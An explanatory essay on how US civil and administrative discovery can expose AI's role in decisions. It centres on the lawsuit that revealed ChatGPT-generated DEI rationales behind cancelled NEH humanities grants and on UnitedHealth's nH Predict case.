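# Litigation discovery as a check on AI-assisted decisions

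## What is discovery, and how can it check a decision made with AI?

Discovery is the pre-trial stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents, answer questions and testify under oath. It reaches further in the United States than almost anywhere else. Insurers, employers and government agencies now make many AI-assisted decisions, meaning decisions about a person or organisation in which somebody used a model's output, whether or not a human signed the result. The people affected rarely see what the model contributed. A lawsuit can reveal it, as one did with ChatGPT's part in the cancellation of some 1,400 American humanities grants.

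Suppose an insurer stops paying for a patient's stay in a nursing facility. The insurer's letter includes a reason (further care is not medically necessary), a deadline for appeal and perhaps a doctor's name, but it doesn't mention AI. The patient cannot tell from the letter whether a model predicted her recovery date before any doctor opened the file, or whether no model was used.

The law does little to help her find out. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (KFF, 2026) cites a survey of 93 insurers across 16 states, in which 84% of the insurers used AI or machine learning for tasks such as prior authorization, the approval a patient needs before treatment. Few federal standards deal specifically with AI in these reviews, and only a few states, such as Utah, require the reviewing company to tell each enrollee about it. ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits,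 would probably override such state laws for plans in which the employer pays claims out of its own funds, and these plans cover most workers with job-based insurance. According to *AI health insurance laws*, an industry guide from RISE, seven states set new rules in 2026, most of which take effect in January 2027 or later.

Outsiders can sometimes obtain the government's own files instead. Under a Medicare pilot that began in January 2026, private technology companies review requests for more than a dozen procedures in six states, and the agency invited them to use AI. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for records about the pilot and obtained about 1,000 pages, as Cohen (2026) describes in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* reports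 that a later batch included letters in which the agency confronted four of the six contractors over backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denials. These records are valuable evidence about the programme, but a patient who wants to know what a model returned on her own request will usually need to bring a legal challenge herself.

### The tools

In federal court, the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure govern discovery. *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* (Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues, 2026) reprints the current text. Each side must first disclose some material without being asked, but only what it may use to support its own case. An insurer can therefore leave an embarrassing model log out of this first exchange, and the patient's lawyer has to ask for it.

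Most lawyers start with a document request. Under Rule 34, the lawyer describes each category of material "with reasonable particularity", and the insurer has 30 days to respond. If the insurer objects, it must state whether it is withholding anything. The rule covers data as well as documents and lets the requesting side "inspect, copy, test, or sample" them. On its face, that wording could support a request to run the model on test cases, though a judge would still have to find the test worth the expense.

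Written questions, called interrogatories, suit plain facts, such as which product the insurer used, who configured it, and which employees saw its output. Each side can normally ask each opponent up to 25, and a company must answer under oath with the information available to it. The lawyer can also ask the insurer to admit a specific fact, for instance that the model's estimate was in the file before the doctor signed. If the insurer does not respond within 30 days, the fact counts as admitted for that case.

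A deposition is sworn oral questioning outside the courtroom. Each side may take ten without the court's permission, and each is normally limited to one day of seven hours. The doctor who signed the denial can testify how long he spent on the file and how often he departs from the model's estimate, but he and most of his colleagues probably cannot explain how the model works. Under Rule 30(b)(6), the lawyer can name the company itself as the witness and list the topics. The company must then choose someone to testify about everything "known or reasonably available to the organization" on those topics, and that person must prepare even if they have never used the system.

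The insurer often bought the model from a vendor that is not a party to the suit. To reach the vendor, the lawyer needs a subpoena, a formal command to an outsider to produce material or testify. *Rule 45. Subpoena*, published by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, gives outsiders more protection than opponents get. The vendor can stop the process by objecting in writing within 14 days at the latest. The lawyer must then ask a judge to order production, and the order must shield the vendor from significant expense. If a subpoena would expose a trade secret, the judge may cancel or narrow it, or may allow production on conditions if the patient shows a substantial need and ensures that the vendor receives reasonable compensation.

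### How far a request can go

Rule 26(b)(1) sets the limit for all of these tools. A party may obtain anything that is not privileged, that is relevant to a claim or defence in the case, and that is "proportional to the needs of the case". Judges weigh six things to decide proportionality:

- the importance of the issues
- the amount of money in dispute
- each side's access to the information
- each side's resources
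- how much the material would help to resolve the issues
- whether the burden or expense outweighs the likely benefit

The emphasis on proportionality is fairly recent. Before December 2015, the rule focused on relevance, and lawyers could seek inadmissible material if it seemed reasonably likely to lead to admissible evidence (Segal, 2017, *Proportionality and necessity under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)*).

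Of the six factors, access to information favors the patient most, since the insurer and its vendor hold nearly all of it. The amount at stake is the least favorable. If the insurer refused a few thousand dollars of care, reconstructing the model as it was on a particular day could easily cost more than the claim is worth. A class action makes that cost easier to justify, because the same records bear on thousands of denials.

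A proposed class action in Minnesota illustrates how judges apply the test. The plaintiffs, among them the estate of a patient, allege that the insurer UnitedHealth used an AI program called nH Predict to deny care after hospital stays. In *The Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required the plaintiffs to show first that the material they wanted was relevant. A party that resists must then show that the material is irrelevant or that producing it would be an undue burden. UnitedHealth filed a sworn declaration that it did not use nH Predict in connection with rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals. The plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary, and the court refused them the documents on those facilities. UnitedHealth also objected that naming everyone involved in ending patients' coverage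 would include thousands of employees. The court took the number seriously but held that naming only the doctors who had reviewed the named plaintiffs' claims was not enough.

Privilege can keep relevant material out of discovery. It covers confidential legal advice, and a related protection covers most documents that a party prepares for litigation. If the insurer's lawyers commission an audit of the model once they expect a lawsuit, that audit may well be protected. The insurer must still disclose that it is withholding material and describe it well enough for the other side to contest the claim.

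### Four routes to the records

What a challenger can get depends on the kind of challenge. In a civil suit against a company, the challenger can use every tool above and normally gets internal policies, messages, data and testimony. Someone who asks a court to review a federal agency's decision normally gets the administrative record, the file of materials the agency considered. The agency assembles that file, and courts start by assuming that officials acted properly and that the file is complete, which is called the presumption of regularity.

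A company that loses a bid for a government contract can file a bid protest, a formal challenge to how the government awarded the contract. Its lawyers normally see the evaluation documents, often under a protective order that forbids them to share competitors' secrets with their client. A patient can appeal an insurance decision to the insurer and then, in many cases, to an independent reviewer. She can normally get her claim file, including the medical records and the criteria the insurer applied, but she cannot depose anyone. It is unclear whether the file must include an AI model's output. Employer plans owe their members a "full and fair" review, but KFF notes that no guidance or updated regulation has yet interpreted that phrase for AI tools.

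An appeal costs little and a class action can cost millions, so the option most people can afford is also the one with the fewest documents to examine.

### What an AI-assisted decision leaves behind

A decision made with a language model can leave at least nine records in different places, so a lawyer who asks for "the AI records" will get an objection. In the table, the deployer is the organisation that used the model to decide, and the vendor is the company that supplied the model. The last column gives only the usual position, because contracts and settings vary.

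| Record | What it contains | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The request that a person or program sent to the model | Deployer, if its software saves prompts; vendor, often only briefly |
| System instructions | Standing text that steers every answer | Whichever company built the application; often nobody keeps old versions |
| Input data | The claim, application or proposal that went into the model | Deployer, though often nobody keeps a copy as it stood that day |
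| Retrieved documents | Passages that software looked up and added to the prompt | Deployer or vendor, if either logs them; otherwise nobody |
| Model version | The exact release and its settings | Vendor |
| Output | The text, score or recommendation that came back | Deployer, if someone saved it to the file; vendor, often only briefly |
| Tool calls | Requests from the model to other software, such as a database search | Whichever company runs the software around the model |
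| Human edits | Changes between the output and the final decision | Deployer, if its software keeps drafts; otherwise nobody |
| Sign-off | The name of the person who approved the decision, and the time | Deployer |

Not every model leaves all nine records. A program that only scores claims has no ordinary prompt, only input fields and an output number. Under zero data retention, the vendor stores no prompts or outputs after processing them, so the only copies are those the deployer saved. The sign-off is the most likely of the nine to survive and probably the least informative, because a name and a time could come from an hour of careful review or a single click.

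A party may have to produce records it doesn't possess. Rule 34 covers material in a party's "possession, custody, or control", and a deployer with a contractual right to get logs from its vendor generally has control of them. If the insurer has such a right, the patient can demand the logs from it instead of subpoenaing the vendor.

### Creating, retaining, preserving and producing

A company's duty to "keep records" consists of four obligations that begin at different times.

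A duty to create a record requires someone to write down, at the time, what the model received and returned. Discovery imposes no such duty. Rule 34 applies only to things that already exist. An interrogatory forces a company to write a new answer, but the company can draw only on what it knows. A duty to retain comes from a standing rule that certain records must be kept for a set period, whether or not anyone sues. A duty to preserve begins once a lawsuit is reasonably expected, and a party must then stop routinely deleting relevant material. The duty to produce comes last, with a valid request, and is subject to privilege and proportionality.

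The gaps between these duties can leave a patient without the evidence she needs. Suppose the vendor deletes prompts and outputs after 30 days, and no retention rule applies. The patient gets her letter in March, appeals in May, loses in July and finds a lawyer in September. The logs were deleted in April, before the insurer had reason to expect a suit. Rule 37(e) lets courts penalize the loss of electronic evidence only if a party should have preserved it for litigation and lost it by failing to take reasonable steps. The insurer can therefore truthfully answer that it has no logs, without having broken any rule.

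### The five links

Discovery can check an AI-assisted decision only if five conditions hold in turn. The person must have notice that a model was involved, and then a claim that survives dismissal. A record must exist, a court must order its production if the other side resists, and somebody must be able to understand it. If each condition had a hypothetical four-in-five chance of holding, independent of the others, all five would hold about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

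The second link is circular. Discovery normally cannot start until the two sides have conferred, and the defendant can ask the judge to dismiss the case at the beginning. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required a complaint to contain enough facts to make the claim plausible, so the patient needs some facts about the model before she can use discovery to learn more about it. Rule 27 allows depositions before a suit, but the petitioner must already be able to set out the facts she wants to establish, so it is a poor way to look for a claim and mainly helps preserve testimony that might be lost.

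Federal law displaced several of the Minnesota plaintiffs' claims, but their contract claims survived because UnitedHealth's coverage documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. If the insurer had promised less, there might have been no discovery. The surviving claims also limited what the plaintiffs could obtain. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered production of documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians, but it was not persuaded that the source code was relevant to a contract claim about who made the decisions.

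Orders of this kind take time. The suit began in 2023, and the court ruled on these requests in March 2026. If a party disobeys such an order, a judge can treat the disputed facts as proved against it or even enter judgment against it.

Records obtained in discovery can also be hard to interpret. The patient's lawyer might receive a log showing that the model took in 300 pages of medical records and returned "16.4 days". The log proves that the insurer used a model and shows what the model predicted. Together with the doctor's testimony, that may be enough to win a claim that the insurer broke a promise to have a physician decide. But if the patient claims that the prediction was wrong or biased, the lawyer still has to find out why it was 16.4 and not 30, and the log may not contain the reason.

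## How did a lawsuit uncover ChatGPT's part in cancelling 1,400 grants?

The scholars who lost their humanities grants were suing a federal agency, so they could normally expect to receive only the administrative record, not the full discovery available to a patient suing her insurer. The record they first received contained 27 documents, which gave no indication that ChatGPT had been involved.

### What a court normally sees

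The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on how federal agencies make decisions, lets a court set aside a decision that is arbitrary. The judge asks whether the agency examined the relevant facts and gave a reason that fits them, not whether she would have decided the same way, and she must answer from "the whole record". In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Colleen McMahon used a common definition of that phrase as everything the decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly. If an official relies on a spreadsheet and an AI model wrote one of its columns, people challenging the decision have a good argument, based on the word "indirectly", that the prompt and the model's answers belong in the record too.

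The Supreme Court set most of the rules in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), a dispute over a highway through a park in Memphis. The Secretary of Transportation had approved the route without written findings, and the government defended it with sworn statements prepared for the lawsuit. The Court refused to rely on reasons supplied afterwards and required judges to review the decision on the material the Secretary had when he made it. It also applied the presumption of regularity and warned judges against questioning officials about how they reached a decision. If an agency made formal findings at the time, a challenger needs a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour before a judge will allow such questions. If it made none, testimony from the officials may be the only way to review the decision.

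A challenger can ask the judge to complete the record with documents that the agency considered but left out, or to go beyond the record with new evidence such as testimony. Courts often require "clear evidence" of a gap before they order an agency to complete its record, according to a decision from a trial court in the First Circuit on FindLaw, though a judge may allow limited discovery once a challenger shows that the record may be incomplete. Clear evidence is hard to get when the agency holds the missing documents.

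*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) is the best-known case in which challengers obtained evidence from outside the official file. The Secretary of Commerce said he wanted a citizenship question on the census to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. Documents the government later added to the record indicated that this had played little part in his decision, and the Supreme Court rejected the explanation as contrived. The Court also held that the trial judge had ordered extra discovery too early, although the later documents largely justified the order. McMahon relied on the case without mentioning that criticism.

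### How ChatGPT's answers got into the spreadsheet

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) pays for research, archives, museums and public programmes. Expert panels, staff and an advisory council assess each application before the chairman decides, and the agency had almost never withdrawn a grant. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end funding connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH staff rated each award made since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "N/A" for its connection to DEI and related subjects.

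On 12 March the agency's leaders met Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two officials in their twenties from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the Executive Office of the President. Neither had worked in government or managed grants before that year. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "equality", and sorted the results under headings including "Craziest Grants".

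Fox used ChatGPT to re-examine the 1,162 grants that staff had rated N/A, according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026). For each grant, he submitted the short description from the agency's spreadsheet and asked whether it related "at all" to DEI. He asked for a factual answer of less than 120 characters, beginning with yes or no and followed by a brief explanation. He did not define DEI or check how ChatGPT interpreted the term, and he did not submit any of the applications or expert reviews.

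Because the question included the words "at all", almost any link could justify a yes, and the 120-character limit left little room for an argument. ChatGPT answered yes for old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra, on the grounds that sharing "valuable cultural heritage" promotes diversity, and yes for restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany. It also answered yes for a documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an atrocity against Black Americans during Reconstruction, because the event had affected Black civil rights.

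Fox copied the answers word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale". For grants that staff had rated high, medium or low, he wrote only that the NEH had identified DEI involvement, and he marked them all as DEI, even those rated low. The combined list went out by email on 17 March, four days after he received the staff ratings, with a "Yes" for DEI beside 1,057 grants.

ChatGPT picked only some of the 1,057 grants. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* could suggest that it picked them all, because it reported that DOGE's investigators used ChatGPT to identify grants for termination. McMahon gave no breakdown, but the filings allow a rough one. About 400 grants had no DEI flag from either the staff or ChatGPT. If these were all among the 1,162 that Fox put to ChatGPT, it answered yes about 760 times, and the staff ratings account for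 the other 300 or so.

When ChatGPT answered "No", Fox and Cavanaugh still treated a grant from President Biden's term as wasteful unless it suited the new administration, and they spared only about 40 grants in the end. Cavanaugh testified that no DEI grant could go on the list of grants to keep, so a "Yes" removed even that slim chance. DOGE would probably have cancelled most of the flagged grants without ChatGPT, which mainly supplied a written reason for cancelling them.

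Nobody told Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, that the rationales had come from ChatGPT. He testified that he did not know Fox had used it and did not think AI was an appropriate tool for the job. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare the grants that his staff had rated N/A, which he called "harmless", but he conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. Between 1 and 3 April Fox sent out more than 1,400 termination notices with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. The notices cited the president's agenda and an executive order that did not mention the NEH. The version that McMahon quoted does not mention ChatGPT or DEI.

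### From 27 documents to 3,700

Three scholarly associations, including the American Council of Learned Societies, sued on 1 May 2025, and the Authors Guild and seven grantees sued on 12 May. McMahon's *NEH Order* (2025), issued on 25 July, granted a preliminary injunction in the Authors Guild case, which suspended the cancellations while the suit went on. The plaintiffs won the injunction without any evidence about ChatGPT. McMahon thought the grantees would probably prove a violation of the First Amendment, which protects free speech. But the plaintiffs, who had not yet had any discovery, failed to persuade her that DOGE had acted without legal authority.

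The government produced 27 documents as its administrative record, all from the NEH. McMahon found in them no contemporaneous explanation of how anyone had selected the grants, who had applied the criteria or what information they had reviewed. The American Council of Learned Societies (2026) later published the exhibits, and their numbering suggests that the first file already included McDonald's "it's your decision" email. It also seems to have included a spreadsheet of ChatGPT's rationales that wasn't labelled as a model's work, so the plaintiffs may have had the output before they could tell what it was.

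Clues of this kind let the plaintiffs overcome the presumption of regularity without a leak or a whistleblower. On 18 December McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete. In the passage Law & Crime quoted, she reasoned from what "the record itself shows". The file pointed to people outside the NEH who had helped make the decision, but it did not include their papers.

Four days later McMahon (2025), in *The Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, required the government to search the files of every agency and person involved in the cancellations, including DOGE and the General Services Administration, which formally employed Fox and Cavanaugh. The search had to cover emails and texts on "any messaging application whatsoever". The government had until 16 January to produce the documents and until 30 January to produce four officials for depositions, and she would not consider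 extensions.

Six months earlier, another judge had considered AI use in a separate suit over cancelled grants. In *Order on Motion to Complete the Administrative Record*, Young (2025) allowed a request to add material on "AI Use" to the record. The ruling is only a few lines long, so a challenger who suspects AI was used may do well to ask about it by name. But Young refused to order a search for DOGE's input because the government told him it had already done one. In her own case, McMahon found that the government had misrepresented to her how complete its record was.

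The first evidence of ChatGPT came from about 3,700 documents that the government produced on 16 January 2026 and from the depositions that followed. The government withheld or redacted some material as privileged, and the two sides narrowed their dispute over it from about 400 entries to 96 documents. On 2 February the judge called the dispute "piddling" and urged the plaintiffs to move past it, according to Law360's *The Authors Guild et al v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. Three days later McMahon (2026), in *The Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, ordered the government to hand over all 96 documents.

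McMahon's reasons could matter in other AI cases. The government claimed attorney-client privilege for emails with DOGE's lawyers but could not identify a law allowing those lawyers to represent the NEH. It also invoked the deliberative process privilege, which protects officials' frank discussion before a decision. An agency could easily try to withhold prompts and draft outputs on the same ground. McMahon held that this privilege does not apply when the lawsuit is about why the government acted, and that it never covers messages that merely carry out a decision. The government then missed her deadline, and on 13 February she wrote, "I am quite tired of your discovery disputes," in an order quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

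Between 23 and 30 January, the plaintiffs' lawyers questioned Cavanaugh, Fox, McDonald and Adam Wolfson, another senior NEH official. Their testimony was at least as useful as the documents. The spreadsheet recorded what Fox had given ChatGPT and its responses, but only the depositions established that he had never defined DEI and that McDonald had known nothing about the use of ChatGPT. When the lawyers showed McDonald some of the rationales, he agreed that several made no sense. In March, Law360 reported, the judge let the plaintiffs repost videos of the depositions online because the witnesses were public officials acting in their official roles.

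### Why the court treated ChatGPT's answers as the government's own

McMahon decided the case on 7 May 2026 without a trial, because she found no real dispute about the facts that mattered. She held first that the cancellations were *ultra vires*, or beyond the powers of the people who made them. Congress gave authority over NEH grants to the agency's chairman and not to DOGE, which the government's own lawyers had described to the Supreme Court as purely advisory. Yet Fox and Cavanaugh drew up the lists, overruled the chairman and sent the notices.

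The cancellations also violated the First Amendment. NEH grants fund the grantees' own speech, not a government message. A new administration may set different priorities for future awards, but McMahon held that it may not cancel existing ones because it dislikes the views it sees in them or associates them with the previous president. On this reasoning, officials broke the law by cancelling grants for a viewpoint they thought was there, whether or not ChatGPT had labelled the projects correctly.

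ChatGPT's answers were most useful as evidence for the equal protection claim, which the plaintiffs added only after seeing the discovery. Equal protection is the constitutional limit on official discrimination by race, religion, sex and similar traits. McMahon found that in hundreds of cases ChatGPT had classified a grant as DEI solely because it concerned a particular group. Fox's spreadsheet also preserved the "No" answers, so McMahon could compare similar projects. ChatGPT had answered no for a programme in which West Texas veterans and their neighbours would discuss war literature, because it "focuses on veterans", but yes for a discussion series about the service of Chinese American veterans.

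Government lawyers argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any such classification. McMahon held that when the government adopts AI-generated classifications in an official action, "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes". She compared the lawyers' argument to the comedian Flip Wilson's line "The devil made me do it." DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the test and adopted the answers. The government could not identify a single grant that Fox had spared after reviewing ChatGPT's rationale and disagreeing with it.

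She cited no precedent on AI output for that rule, but the facts made it easy to apply. Fox had pasted in the answers unedited, and he defended several of them under oath. He said the Colfax documentary was DEI because "It's focused on a singular race." A case in which an official read the output and then did their own analysis would be harder to decide. Even then, the agency would need some record that the analysis took place.

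McMahon's explanation of why ChatGPT answered as it did was less well supported. She suggested that it might have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please him. That is plausible, but she cited no test of the model, and on the rough figures above it still answered no about 400 times. Her opinion does not identify the version Fox used, so anyone who re-ran his prompt could be testing a different model. These gaps did not affect the result, because the plaintiffs had to prove what officials did with the answers, not how ChatGPT produced them.

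The judgment declared the cancellations void and ordered the government to rescind the notices and inform every affected grantee. It did not order the government to pay anyone, so grantees seeking money may have to bring a separate case in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims against the United States. The government normally has 60 days to appeal such a judgment, but whether it appealed is unconfirmed.

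The court never ruled on the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, even though the dispute over the record had depended on that statute's "whole record" rule. In 2025 the Supreme Court issued two emergency orders suggesting that some claims under the Act over cancelled grants belong in the Court of Federal Claims. The plaintiffs did not need those claims because they also had constitutional ones. A grantee who can argue only that a cancellation was arbitrary might lose in the district court before seeing any documents.

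### The deleted messages

Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had all used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically, and some of their messages were gone. The scholarly associations asked for sanctions. McMahon assumed that the officials should have preserved the messages and had not taken reasonable steps to do so, but she denied the request. The plaintiffs had won without the messages, so their deletion had not harmed the case, and the plaintiffs had not proved that anyone meant to keep evidence from them.

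Most of the evidence about what the lost messages said comes from the people who failed to keep them. Fox testified that he and his colleagues used Signal "to coordinate where we were" and did the real work by email or on government phones. Cavanaugh said he had sent limited updates to DOGE's leadership. Some of those updates also survived as emails, which support part of his account, but nobody can check the rest. McDonald had written mainly to members of the NEH's advisory council, who had no part in the cancellations, though he also said he wanted his communications to be "protected". McMahon accepted that the plaintiffs "may well be right" that the lost messages would have supported their case.

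### What the ChatGPT evidence changed

The preliminary injunction is the best reason to doubt that the ChatGPT evidence decided the case. To get it, the plaintiffs had already shown that they would probably win on free speech, and the government later said it did not dispute that it had cancelled grants for their perceived connection to DEI. But discovery changed the rest of the case. In July the plaintiffs could not show that DOGE had made the decisions and had no equal protection claim, but by May they had won on both issues.

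But most of that change came from ordinary evidence. Emails and testimony established that DOGE was in charge, and the list of search terms Fox wrote himself was direct evidence that he had sorted grants by race and sexual orientation. The plaintiffs would probably have won all three claims without ChatGPT's answers as evidence. The answers added a stated reason for each cancellation, in words that officials had adopted, and because of them the court had to decide who was responsible for a model's output.

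The records survived because of how Fox happened to work. He put the grant descriptions and ChatGPT's answers in a spreadsheet, and on 3 April he emailed himself a separate file of his keyword results with the subject line "Crazy grants". If he had typed his questions into a browser and noted only a yes or no for each grant, the plaintiffs would have received those labels with no explanation. McMahon cited Fox's files and testimony as evidence of what ChatGPT had done, not logs from OpenAI, the company that runs it. She did not say that federal records law had preserved the files.

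An honest search of the NEH alone might also have missed ChatGPT's role, because nobody at the agency knew that Fox had used it, according to the American Council of Learned Societies. The plaintiffs needed an order covering DOGE's files. They got one six months after the Supreme Court had made such orders harder to obtain.

### The Supreme Court's limit on discovery into DOGE

That ruling came in a public-records case. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, had asked DOGE for documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The government replied that the Act did not apply because DOGE only advises the president and is not an "agency". As McMahon recounts, a trial judge allowed limited discovery into whether DOGE had substantial authority of its own, and an appeals court declined to stop it. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told the lower courts to narrow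 the order so that the government did not have to disclose what DOGE had recommended to others in the executive branch, or whether they had followed its advice. The Court also called for judicial restraint over discovery into the executive branch's internal communications. Three justices dissented.

The plaintiffs in the NEH case obtained this kind of material, including DOGE's lists of grants to cancel, its exchanges with McDonald and testimony about who made the final decisions. There is good reason to treat the two cases differently, because CREW wanted to establish what kind of body DOGE was, while the scholars were challenging a decision DOGE had made. DOGE's communications were the best evidence of that decision. But McMahon did not discuss the CREW order when she overruled the government's privilege claims in February. She cited it in her final judgment for a different purpose. If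 courts cannot examine what happens to DOGE's recommendations, she reasoned, the Administrative Procedure Act gives people no adequate way to challenge them, and courts must be able to hear a claim that DOGE exceeded its powers.

Government lawyers could use the CREW order in future cases to resist disclosing an AI's answers. If an adviser runs a prompt and passes the answers to an agency head, the lawyers could describe them as a recommendation within the executive branch. That argument would be weak in the NEH case, because DOGE overruled the agency's head, but stronger where the agency head was free to ignore the advice. A challenger might then have to show that the adviser had really made the decision in order to get the documents that would prove it.

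## What must a private company hand over about its algorithm?

A private company has no official record that a court presumes to be complete, so once a claim against it survives dismissal, the plaintiff can use every tool of civil discovery. The two sides then argue mainly about relevance, which depends on which claims survived. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, the Minnesota suit over nH Predict, the surviving claims rested on a promise in UnitedHealth's insurance documents.

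### A promise that clinicians would decide

The plaintiffs had Medicare Advantage plans, private insurance that provides Medicare benefits under contract with the government. They brought seven state-law claims, including bad faith, unjust enrichment and unfair competition. Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of them in February 2025 because the Medicare Act displaced them. Since 2003 the Act has displaced nearly all state law on these plans, even law consistent with the federal standards, except for rules on licensing and solvency.

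The two claims that survived were breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that the law reads into a contract. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), a court can resolve them without applying any state's standards for insurers, by comparing UnitedHealth's conduct with the promise in its own documents that clinicians would make coverage decisions. The Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reported another part of Judge Tunheim's reasoning, that UnitedHealth had allegedly described its decision-makers "without mention of any artificial intelligence".

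Tunheim could also have dismissed the case because none of the plaintiffs had finished the four levels of appeal that Medicare patients must normally complete before going to court. The plaintiffs alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and that it paid the few claims that got near the last level, so that no case ever became ready for a judge. Tunheim had to take those allegations as true at that stage, and he waived the requirement.

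In June 2025 he confirmed that the contract claims covered only breaches of the plan documents' terms, so the main question is who made the decisions. The plaintiffs could win by proving that software made them, even if its estimates were good. Proof of bad estimates would not help them much if a doctor actually decided each case.

### Eight patients or a whole class?

In August 2025 UnitedHealth asked the court to split discovery into two stages. The first would cover only whether the company had used nH Predict in place of physicians to deny nursing-facility care to the eight named plaintiffs. UnitedHealth would then ask for judgment without a trial, and the plaintiffs could get expert and class-wide discovery only if their own claims survived.

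Staging discovery can save a great deal of money when a question that can be settled quickly might end a case. But these plaintiffs allege a systematic practice, and eight files are poor evidence of one. A doctor's name on each of eight denials looks like the review that UnitedHealth promised, but hundreds of denials under the same name, all close to the model's predicted date, might suggest that the doctor was deferring to the model.

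Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins, who handles discovery in the case, refused UnitedHealth's request to conduct discovery in stages in September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2025) gives several reasons. The promised savings assumed that UnitedHealth would win at the first stage, and if it lost, the parties would have to go through discovery and summary judgment twice. The two sides would also argue over which stage each document belonged to, since evidence about the named patients and the class overlapped. UnitedHealth had also resisted discovery at each earlier step, before it asked for stages.

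Elkins also turned down the plaintiffs' first motion to compel as premature and told the two sides to negotiate. In January 2026 the plaintiffs filed a second one.

### The order of March 2026

In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March, Elkins ruled on seven categories of material. In the table, post-acute care means care after a hospital stay, and naviHealth is the UnitedHealth subsidiary that uses nH Predict.

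| Category | UnitedHealth had to produce | UnitedHealth could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | Policies and training for nursing-facility claims since January 2017; documents that discuss or analyse nH Predict | Documents on compliance with general medical standards; facilities where it did not use the tool |
| Development | How nH Predict works, its goals and expected benefits, whether its designers meant it to supplant physicians, and who they were | Source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines |
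| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle post-acute claims, and on projected savings | Company-wide value, revenue and profits |
| Investigations | Government investigations of nH Predict or other AI in post-acute claims | Internal investigations of its other algorithms and AI tools |
| Staff incentives | Evaluations, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of naviHealth's other staff |
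| Oversight | The internal AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict, and its members' names | Nothing |
| People involved | Names and contact details of those who helped decide to end coverage for 300 patients; everyone who trained staff to use the tool | Names for the rest of the class |

UnitedHealth did not want to produce anything from before July 2019, when it began using nH Predict. Elkins wanted the plaintiffs to be able to compare its practice before and after that date. She cited a Senate investigation which found that the company's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and the tool. *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) gives the rates as 8.7% in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. Because the software was introduced at the same time as a new company took over the reviews, those figures cannot separate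 the effects of the two changes, but the older policies and staff records might help to do so.

The documents about UnitedHealth's purchase of naviHealth also matter. If they show that executives justified the purchase by the number of nursing days it would cut, the plaintiffs can ask how the executives expected to cut those days while doctors decided each case independently. UnitedHealth argued, fairly, that an ordinary wish for profit doesn't prove bad faith.

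The ruling on the AI Review Board may have the widest effect. UnitedHealth argued that the board was irrelevant to a contract claim, and Elkins rejected that outright. Many companies now have such committees, and their minutes are an obvious thing for a plaintiff to request. That could encourage committees to oversee AI more carefully or to write less down.

The refusal on internal investigations covers only UnitedHealth's "other algorithms or AI tools". An internal review of nH Predict itself would seem to fall under the separate order to produce documents analysing that tool, unless the review is privileged.

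### "The tool does not decide"

UnitedHealth's main defence was that the plaintiffs had misunderstood the software. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, handle the cases at naviHealth. They can approve care, but only the roughly 122 medical directors, all physicians, can deny it. According to the company's sworn declarations, the directors do not rely on nH Predict.

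The tool compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates, among other things, how long she will stay. Coordinators use the estimate to plan her discharge and to help choose when to review whether she still needs the facility. A year earlier, Tunheim had recorded that UnitedHealth denied "any use" of nH Predict. That denial may have concerned only coverage decisions, but the later account is far more useful to the plaintiffs.

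Even if all of it is accurate, the estimate could still affect who loses coverage. A coordinator who schedules a review for day 14 because the model predicted discharge around then creates an opportunity to end coverage that day. The plaintiffs go further, alleging that staff who departed from the estimates risked discipline or dismissal. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days. Potter is a critic of the industry, and those documents became public through the news outlet STAT, not through discovery. The personnel records that Elkins ordered to be produced should show whether anyone enforced the target.

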